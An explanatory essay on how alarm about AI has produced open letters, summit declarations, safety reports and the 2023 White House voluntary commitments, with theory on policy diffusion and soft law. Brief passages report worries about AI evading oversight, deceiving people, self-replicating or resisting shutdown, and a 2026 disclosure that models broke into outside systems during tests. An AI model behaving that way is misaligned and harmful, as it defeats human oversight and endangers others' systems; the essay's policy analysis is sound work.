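# How shared alarm about AI produces statements, pledges and new bodies, and when these become binding rules

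## How concern spreads, and how copying differs from commitment

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and promises through which governments, companies and international organisations try to direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. It has grown quickly since 2023, mostly in response to worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Typically, scientists sign an open letter, governments sign a declaration at a summit, companies publish pledges, or a ministry sets up an institute to study and test the models, often based on one abroad.

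Most of the declarations and pledges are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires and no authority can enforce. A binding rule is a legal duty that some body can enforce. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the promises are an early stage of the law or a way of delaying it. The concepts they need for that argument come largely from older research on subjects such as trade policy, schools and hospitals, and arms control.

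### How widely people share the concern

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. When Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries in spring 2025, the most common answer was equal concern and excitement. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported medians of 42% for that answer, 34% for more concerned and 16% for more excited.

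In September 2026, Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported with three Pew colleagues on a survey of 37 countries. People were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs and economic inequality, and the report found that concern had grown in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. Five days later Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported on a survey by the polling company Gallup, also covering 37 countries, which found that optimism outweighed concern overall, although Western countries showed high levels of worry. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, noted that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot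 and still expect it to eliminate a neighbour's job. Alarm is strongest in rich and Western countries, and the results rule out any simple statement that the world is alarmed.

Fear of catastrophe is separate from worry about work. In a poll of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France that Politico reported in September 2026, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate, substantial or almost inevitable. About a quarter of respondents chose "moderate", so the majority depends on counting them. Between 45% and 51% wanted AI development to slow down, and between 31% and 40% wanted more powerful models for their benefits. Vesti.az reported the poll to Russian-language readers in *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* ("Most residents of six countries saw AI as a threat to humanity").

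Public concern about AI changes over years, whereas declarations and institutes tend to arrive in clusters. Concern may help explain why a government wants to act, but it is much less useful for explaining why that government then does almost exactly what another has just done.

### Four routes by which a policy travels

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another "diffusion". Similar policies alone do not establish it, because two governments alarmed by the same product launch may each decide independently to convene an expert panel. E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations* explains that most diffusion studies therefore look first for evidence of interdependent decisions, in which one government's choice changed what another did.

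Where such evidence exists, *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews four main explanations. The first is coercion, in which a powerful state or an international lender threatens sanctions, or offers aid on condition that the recipient adopts the policy. For example, a country might sell advanced chips only to partners that accept its AI safety rules. The second is competition, in which a government changes its policy without being threatened, because a rival for trade or investment has changed its own. A ministry might drop a testing requirement for fear that AI developers will move to a neighbouring country.

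Learning means adopting a policy because evidence from elsewhere suggests that it works. For example, a regulator might require a test after seeing it catch dangerous faults abroad. The remaining route is emulation, which means adopting a policy or body because respected peers have it, rather than because anyone has shown it to work. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett use this term in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of economic and political liberalism. The 2007 review calls it social construction, the idea that expert communities and international organisations define what a proper modern state ought to have.

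From a distance, learning and emulation look the same: country A does something and country B follows. Several observations can separate them.

- Timing is the easiest to check. If B founds its institute before A's has produced any results, B cannot have learned from those results.
- The choice of example also matters. A government that is learning should pay attention to whoever got good results, including obscure countries, and should study failures as well. One that is emulating will look to countries of high standing or to those it regards as its equals.
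- Bad news about the original should make a learner amend or abandon the copy. An emulator has less reason to care, so long as the original keeps its prestige.
- A learner has reason to take the parts that do the work and adapt them to local conditions. A copy that keeps the name and the organisation chart but leaves out the budget or the powers looks more like emulation.

None of these is conclusive alone. On timing, for example, B might have learned something useful from A's first months, such as how to recruit engineers on civil service pay, without learning whether the institute made anything safer. Copying a well-regarded peer can also be sensible when a decision is urgent and nobody has evidence yet. Emulation describes why a policy was adopted, and the policy may still turn out to be good.

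Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, concluding a volume of studies on the spread of market and democratic reforms, doubted that governments often learn in the textbook sense, because doing so demands too much information and too much skill in inference. They found strong support for competition and emulation as explanations for the spread. Cause and effect were unclear to governments even for privatisation, although economists largely agreed on it and there was much experience to study. Policies for frontier models have had only a few years to produce results. When an AI policy spreads fast between governments, it therefore seems reasonable to treat emulation as the likelier explanation and to ask for positive evidence before calling it learning.

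### Why organisations grow alike, and what they do afterwards

Companies copy one another too. The standard explanation comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 article by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. Its title alludes to Max Weber's image of bureaucracy as a cage. Weber had attributed the growth of bureaucracy to market competition, among other causes, but DiMaggio and Powell argued that by their own time the state and the professions were driving it. They also argued that once organisations form a recognisable field, managers' rational efforts to change their own organisations paradoxically make all of them more similar.

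They described three processes. The coercive one is pressure from regulators and others on whom an organisation depends. In the mimetic one, managers who do not know what will work copy someone who appears to know. In the normative one, members of a profession, who share the same training, carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. An AI company might meet all three at once. A large customer asks to see its safety framework, a published policy on the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company has none, so it borrows the outline of a competitor's, and the person who writes it used to work for that competitor.

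DiMaggio and Powell argued that organizations tend to become more alike when their goals are ambiguous or their technology is poorly understood, among other conditions. Both conditions apply to AI safety, since specialists have no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough. One would therefore expect AI companies' safety documents to converge even if no company knew whether the documents did any good.

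None of this shows whether an organisation will do what it has copied, which is the subject of *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Meyer and Rowan distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, from the work people do day to day. They argue that organisations adopt structures that society regards as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so, whether or not the structures are effective. But general rules made for appearances often fit the work badly. Enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work, and an honest inspection would make the organisation's inconsistencies public.

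The usual solution is decoupling, which means keeping a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. In Meyer and Rowan's account, managers do this by stating goals vaguely, leaving technical matters to professionals whom nobody supervises closely, and turning inspection into a ceremony. They also replace hard measures with easy ones. One of the article's examples is hospitals, which treat patients rather than cure them and try to ignore information on cure rates. An AI company could do the equivalent by reporting how many tests it had run and leaving out whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

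Meyer and Rowan argued that some organisations decouple policy from practice more than others. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, which limits how far its practice can drift from its claims, but nobody can inspect a school's output that way. A frontier model's safety is currently closer to a school's output in how hard it is to inspect, though better tests would change that. Meyer and Rowan also denied that the good faith shown in organisations that decouple is fraudulent. Staff often believe in the policy and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. So a company's conduct can fall short of its policy even if the company did not lie and its safety staff are sincere.

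Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions mostly with examples from schools, hospitals and public agencies, and did not measure how common decoupling is. Their argument is a good reason to check what a company did after it signed something, but it does not show what that company did.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

To describe the text that the parties signed, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three measures of how law-like an arrangement is. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others may judge their behaviour by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the extent to which the parties have authorised third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes,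 and possibly make further rules.

Agreements vary in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they delegate. Each is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

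To see how the measures work, suppose everyone agrees that developers should test an AI model before releasing it. Thirty governments might declare that "developers should test frontier models appropriately before release" and add that the declaration creates no legal obligations. A company might instead pledge: "Before releasing a frontier model, we will spend twenty days testing whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will publish the results." Or a parliament might pass a statute: "No developer may release a frontier model until a licensed laboratory has tested it for twenty days for its capacity to help a novice make a biological weapon." The statute would also set fines, empower a regulator to stop a release, and let developers appeal to the courts.

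| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Low: the signatories disclaim any legal duty | Low: "appropriately" could mean anything | Low: nobody has authority to interpret it |
| Company pledge | Low: the company can withdraw it at will | High: it names the hazard, the duration and the publication | Low: the company judges its own compliance |
| Statute | High: breach is unlawful | High: it names the hazard, the duration and the tester | High: laboratory, regulator and courts all have a part |

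The pledge is far more precise than the declaration but no more binding. Readers can easily miss this because detailed language sounds like law. Abbott and colleagues observed that even some non-binding texts are remarkably precise, and supposed that their backers hope the precision will give them more political weight. If the company let an outside laboratory run the tests and publish its own findings, that would increase delegation somewhat without changing obligation.

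Statutes also vary in how precise they are and who interprets them. A law that required developers to "take appropriate steps" and named no regulator would be binding but vague, with no particular body responsible for interpreting it. A law that required "reasonable care" would be worded just as vaguely, but it could become very demanding if courts and an agency applied it case by case. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, works this way. Abbott and colleagues rank this combination of loose wording and strong delegation almost equal to the hardest kind of law.

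The measures deliberately leave out how strict a rule is and whether anyone complies with it. A twenty-day minimum changes nothing for a company that already tests for forty days, whereas a vaguer instruction to test thoroughly might lead it to do more. Abbott and colleagues kept compliance out of the definition so that researchers could ask separately whether more law-like rules produce more of it. Decoupling can happen under a statute as well as under a pledge. The company in the example might keep its pledge in full, while a developer under the statute picks the most lenient laboratory it can find.

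### Stepping stone or substitute

Harder law is not always better. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argued that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, and that these have advantages in some circumstances. The dispute about AI is over what soft arrangements lead to.

On the stepping-stone view, voluntary commitments prepare the way for binding rules. Signatories get used to a practice, other people come to expect it of them, and those who have publicly endorsed a principle find it awkward to oppose a law that contains it. Abbott and colleagues described a similar process among states, in which non-binding declarations can shape conduct and expectations over time and so lead to harder agreements. Their clearest case is human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, and the International Covenant on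 Civil and Political Rights turned much of it into binding obligations, but not until 1966. They also mentioned regimes that stayed as law-like as they had been or became less so, and took no position on whether there is a general trend.

On the substitution view, voluntary commitments delay binding rules by relieving the pressure for them. The public hears that companies have promised to act, legislators turn to other business, and the companies remain free to change their minds. Meyer and Rowan provide part of the mechanism by explaining how adopting a policy can earn an organisation trust before anyone knows whether the policy works. They were writing about organisations, though, so defenders of the substitution view still have to show that trust in a company delays legislation.

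The two views lead to different predictions. If the stepping-stone view is right, statutes should borrow definitions, thresholds and reporting duties from earlier pledges. Companies that signed should resist legislation less than those that did not, because they already bear the cost and a law would impose it on their competitors. Legislatures should also pass laws sooner on subjects covered by a pledge than on comparable subjects without a pledge. If the substitution view is right, pledges should appear when a bill looks likely to pass, and companies and officials should then cite them as a reason not to pass it. Public and legislative attention should fall after the signing, an effect researchers have tested for in experiments. Laws should come late, and mainly after a failure has discredited the pledge.

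The same history often fits both views. Suppose a 2026 statute repeats the wording of a 2023 pledge. The pledge looks like a stepping stone, and it evidently shaped the law's content, but a statute might have passed in 2024 without it, and nobody can observe whether that would have happened. The same wave of alarm may also have produced both texts, in which case the pledge neither hastened nor delayed the law. Comparisons between similar places with and without pledges would help most, but they are scarce. The absence of a law after two or three years is weak evidence for either view, given how long the human rights covenant took. Each view could also be right about a different part of the same pledge, if its reporting promises become law while its existence makes a proposal to license developers seem less urgent.

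Evidence on these points has to come from particular cases, and five questions apply to each of them:

1. What set it off? A sudden event and a slow rise in concern are different triggers, and an existing threat of legislation is another.
2. Which earlier text or body did its designers copy, if any, and could they have known by then whether the original worked?
3. Who promised what, to whom, and by what date?
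4. What did the signatories do afterwards, and did anyone other than the signatories check?
5. How did the text rate on obligation, precision and delegation when the parties adopted it, and has any part of it since gained legal force?

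## From the open letters of 2023 to the Bletchley Declaration and later summits

In 2023, a little over seven months after an open letter expressed alarm about advanced AI, 28 governments and the European Union issued a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Three more summits followed in other countries, but nothing signed at any of the four is law.

### Two letters in the spring of 2023

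The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

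The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit these protocols, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They denied that they were asking for a halt to AI development in general, and gave human cloning as an example of a technology that society had already put on hold. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories quoted this and replied that the point had come.

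By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, the letter had over 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also listed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, among the signatories. The total eventually passed 31,000. No leading laboratory announced the pause, and no government imposed one. Even a six-month pause that began immediately would have ended in September, before the governments met.

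The second letter, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, was a single sentence. Its signatories held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In it, the organisers said that they hoped to open up discussion and that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did.

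The pause letter specified an action, how long it should last and who should take it, so by the autumn it was clear that its main demand had not been met. The one-sentence statement called for no specific action from anyone. A chief executive could sign it and keep training models, which may be part of the reason three of them signed. The signatories endorsed only that sentence, but Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went further in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He called for guardrails, new institutions and an international effort on the scale of the one that had reduced the risk of nuclear war.

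### Whether the letters caused the summit

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. The best evidence about his reasons is the government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It cited a warning by dozens of leading experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. So the government used the statement to justify the summit.

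This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that had already decided to hold a summit would also have quoted the warning. The same press release mentions several earlier events. In May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had discussed a shared approach to AI at their summit in Hiroshima. Britain had also launched a £100 million expert taskforce on AI. Eight days is a short time to conceive an international summit and prepare to announce it on the day of a meeting with the American president, as Sunak did, so some of the planning was probably under way before the statement came out.

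Britain also had its own motives. Officials said in the release that the country ranked third in AI behind the United States and China, that the sector employed 50,000 people, and that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act faster. They also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI. Five days later, Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech in which Sunak would present the country as a possible seat for a global regulator. Some of this is what scholars of policy diffusion call competition, since Britain wanted to attract the companies and the regulator before other countries did.

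There is little sign that the summit's agenda followed from the letters' demands. Officials did not mention a pause or moratorium in the announcement. They wanted countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks, which falls far short of stopping the training of new models. The extinction statement fits the agenda better, but its signatories asked only that governments treat the risk as a priority, a request that almost any summit on AI safety would have satisfied.

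A further difficulty is that the same people were involved in both the statement and the summit. The three executives Sunak met in May all signed the statement at the end of that month, and a week later two of them, Hassabis and Amodei, supplied approving quotes for the government's press release. The statement and the summit may both have come out of conversations already going on.

The extinction statement probably affected the timing of the announcement and made it easier for officials to talk about catastrophe in public. Britain would probably have convened a meeting on AI without it, perhaps with a different emphasis. The pause letter had no visible effect on the announcement, though it had helped put the subject in the news two months earlier. Internal government papers from May 2023 would settle most of these questions.

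### What the governments signed at Bletchley

By late summer Bletchley Park had announced that it would host the summit, and that Sunak had appointed two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, to run about three months of negotiations with the leading AI nations and experts. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that before the summit they had also gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain and encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies. Around the time of the summit, Britain launched an AI safety institute, a public body for testing advanced models.

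The UK government published the agreement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The 28 countries that agreed to it included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The governments went further on risk than one might expect of so mixed a group. They wrote that "frontier" AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted that harm might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what its makers want. They did not use the word "extinction", but the United States and China had both endorsed a concern that many officials would have thought eccentric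 a year before.

The declaration does not oblige anyone to act. Its main verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" and "encourage", and the word "appropriate" occurs nine times, counting "context-appropriate". The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, which leaves each of them to decide whether to act. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The declaration sets no deadlines, though the signatories said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They also agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but did not specify its funding or members.

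The declaration therefore rates low on obligation, precision and delegation, much like the imaginary one on "appropriate" testing. Its softness probably made it possible for both the United States and China to sign. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls it a political commitment to international collaboration and argues that states have valued the flexibility and informality of the summits. Abbott and Snidal made much the same general case for soft agreements. A sceptic would want to know whether later summits used the opportunity that Bletchley had created.

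### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Twenty-five of those countries had been at Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand were new. China, Brazil and Ireland had been at Bletchley but did not sign the ministers' statement.

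The ministers wrote of "severe risks" rather than "catastrophic" ones, but described them much more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley. They said a model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds, meaning the levels of capability or risk at which a model would be severely dangerous unless somebody took precautions. Their stated ambition was to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This was the most precise undertaking about risk in any of the government declarations in the series, but it was only an ambition, and nobody was in charge of meeting it.

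The Seoul summit also widened the agenda. Leaders declared safety, innovation and inclusivity to be interrelated goals, and the ministers gave each its own chapter, covering topics such as access to computing for small firms, workers' skills and linguistic diversity. Leading companies made separate safety pledges at the summit, and the leaders noted these pledges in their declaration.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the safety agenda shrank. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries, including China and co-organiser India, signed the final statement, which called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The signatories prioritised wider access to the technology and warned against market concentration. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussion of AI's risks had been sidelined and that AI's energy demand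 was on the programme. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement, an odd outcome for the third summit in a series that Britain had started. In Rachovitsa's reading, Britain had moved away from AI safety to align itself with the new American priorities. The Paris statement is a different text from the Paris Declaration, a later pledge from November 2026.

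The declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 drew broad support. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories when the declaration came out. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The United States and Britain returned as signatories. Russia and Ukraine both signed, as did Iran and Israel.

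In the New Delhi declaration, the signatories agreed on very little about danger. The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in it, and neither does any mention of Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the subject. There the signatories noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the text is about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access, training, scientific research and energy efficiency. These are serious concerns for a country without its own large AI companies, and they deserve a summit, but they are different from the dangers experts warned about in 2023.

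The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley Declaration, although the Bletchley Declaration was no more binding. Fortune (2026) reported that leading AI companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments at the New Delhi summit. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure supply chains for computer chips and to counter Chinese AI efforts. India could do this in the same week as it signed a declaration with China because the declaration didn't constrain either country.

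| Summit | Who signed | Main themes | Wording on risk | Safety work carried over or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | Frontier AI risk, shared science | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Starts the series and a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; not China | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | "Severe risks", with weapons and evasion of oversight as examples | Keeps the report; adds a plan for thresholds |
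| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China; not the US or UK | Access, ethics, sustainability | Risk a side topic | Drops the thresholds |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and the EU, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Development, skills, access | No mention of risk | Mentions no earlier summit |

Changes of government and of host probably weakened the summit texts at least as much as the growing number of signatories may have. Britain wanted to discuss frontier risk and India wanted to discuss development, and each wrote its agenda accordingly. American policy also changed after President Trump took office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Four summits are too few to show that adding signatories weakened the text, and Bletchley counts against that explanation, since a varied group including both the United States and China signed the strongest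 language about catastrophe.

Each later host copied the format of the first summit, in which a country invites leaders and companies, the governments sign a declaration, and companies may make promises alongside it. The hosts were much more willing to drop the first summit's subject. This resembles emulation more than learning, because France and India kept the prestigious parts of the event without any evidence that such summits had made AI safer. One could argue in their defence that a regular meeting is useful even when its topic changes, because governments will already have a meeting planned if their alarm returns.

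None of the four declarations has since gained legal force. On the stepping-stone view, the language should have hardened from one summit to the next. It did so briefly between Bletchley and Seoul, then softened. This does not establish the substitution view, which requires evidence that governments held back from legislating because they had a declaration to point to. The series does show that a non-binding text can lapse. The clearest example is the Seoul ministers' thresholds, since no signatory had a duty to produce them or even to explain why they were missing.

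### The International AI Safety Report

One promise from Bletchley was kept. Britain had proposed there that Bengio lead a "State of the Science" report on what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies and ministers resolved to work together on future ones. The first full edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second followed in February 2026.

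According to Rachovitsa, about 100 AI experts worked on the 2025 edition under Bengio. They had an advisory panel of representatives from thirty countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and from the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The British science ministry provided operational support. The experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Malicious use includes fake content and the manipulation of public opinion. Malfunctions include loss of control over an AI system, as well as bias and unreliability. Effects on society include job losses and breaches of privacy and copyright.

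So the subject that governments gradually removed from their declarations stayed in the report, probably partly because governments left the drafting to scientists and only advised, whereas every signatory to a declaration must agree to every sentence. The report is also the most direct link between the open letters and anything governments later produced, because Bengio had signed both letters before he became its chair.

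The report has survived, but its influence is harder to establish. It imposes no duties, and no government has to respond to its findings. The signatories in New Delhi did not mention it, although the second edition had appeared only weeks before. Rachovitsa praises it as the first comprehensive and authoritative shared understanding of AI safety, and credits its design with building political as well as scientific consensus. The claim about political consensus is hard to accept, because within weeks of the first edition, governments in Paris showed that they could have the same summary of the evidence and still disagree about whether to discuss it.

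### Two later letters

While the summits turned to other subjects, the Future of Life Institute went further than its 2023 letter, which had asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It had no end date, and these conditions might never be met. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

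No government has enacted the prohibition, but the demand has gained new backers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has support from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and many others. Its text, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the call for a ban almost word for word and adds more technical demands, such as an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. The Future of Life Institute is also a backer, so this is partly the same campaign with more allies. But a teachers' union and a church group can press legislators whom AI researchers would struggle to reach.

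World leaders spoke about the race to superintelligence at the United Nations in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Institute's response, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. It is unclear whether the 2025 statement helped prompt the speeches. AI companies had separately caused much alarm that summer, when several disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

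The Center for AI Safety also issued another statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, this time about a single company. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but say they single it out because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had signed the Center's statement on extinction three and a half years earlier.

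The signatories are an unusually mixed group. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that safety researchers and open-source advocates had signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. People with such different aims can agree that a company is untrustworthy without agreeing on what to do about it, and the statement contains no proposal for a law, a test or a pause. The signatories write that readers "must reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, but they do not explain how.

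Constantin reported that the Center's charge about weakened pledges referred to February 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety framework and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic changed the policy itself, as anyone who makes a voluntary commitment is free to do, so this is not decoupling.

The Center timed the statement for the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the offering went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures. One day was too little time for the statement to affect the offering, and regulators and customers have had only a couple of weeks to react.

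## The 2023 White House commitments and what the companies did

At Bletchley, governments could only encourage AI companies to behave well. More than three months earlier, in July 2023, the White House had asked companies directly for promises and obtained eight. Sixteen companies eventually signed, and researchers later scored each one on how well it could show that it had kept them.

### Eight promises

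President Biden and Vice President Harris met technology leaders in May 2023 to stress the leaders' responsibility to make safe products, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks*. On 21 July, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments. He said the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to ensure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

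No single event seems to have prompted the commitments. The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had announced other measures on responsible AI two months earlier. Six months before the commitments, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Officials mentioned neither of that spring's open letters in the text of the commitments.

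The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous abilities and flaws, using both staff and outside experts (a practice called red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and all that a thief would need to run a copy;
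4. reward outsiders who find and report faults;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it falls short and how it did in safety tests;
7. give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about the technology.

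The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the commitments, limits any promise about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4. A company well behind OpenAI could therefore have signed while committing to almost no testing. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them, officials changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Apple signed in July 2024.

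The commitments rate low on obligation, since a company that broke them faced no penalty. Their precision is uneven. The promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it is reasonably exact, but on social risks the companies "commit generally" to things like "protecting children". The text sets no deadlines and no minimum amount of testing. There is no delegation, because officials gave nobody the job of interpreting the promises or checking on them.

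Officials described the commitments as a stopgap, "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House's fact sheet issued that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lawyers at the firm DWT expected binding rules to take time and thought the commitments might serve as a framework for them.

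This was the stepping-stone view as official policy, and for a while events supported it. Biden signed an executive order that October, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said the order built on the companies' promises. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody enforces the commitments, so there was no need to repeal them. Nobody withdrew them either, and on paper they have outlasted the binding measure that grew out of them.

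### Turning promises into scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the White House text, and applied them to all sixteen companies. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

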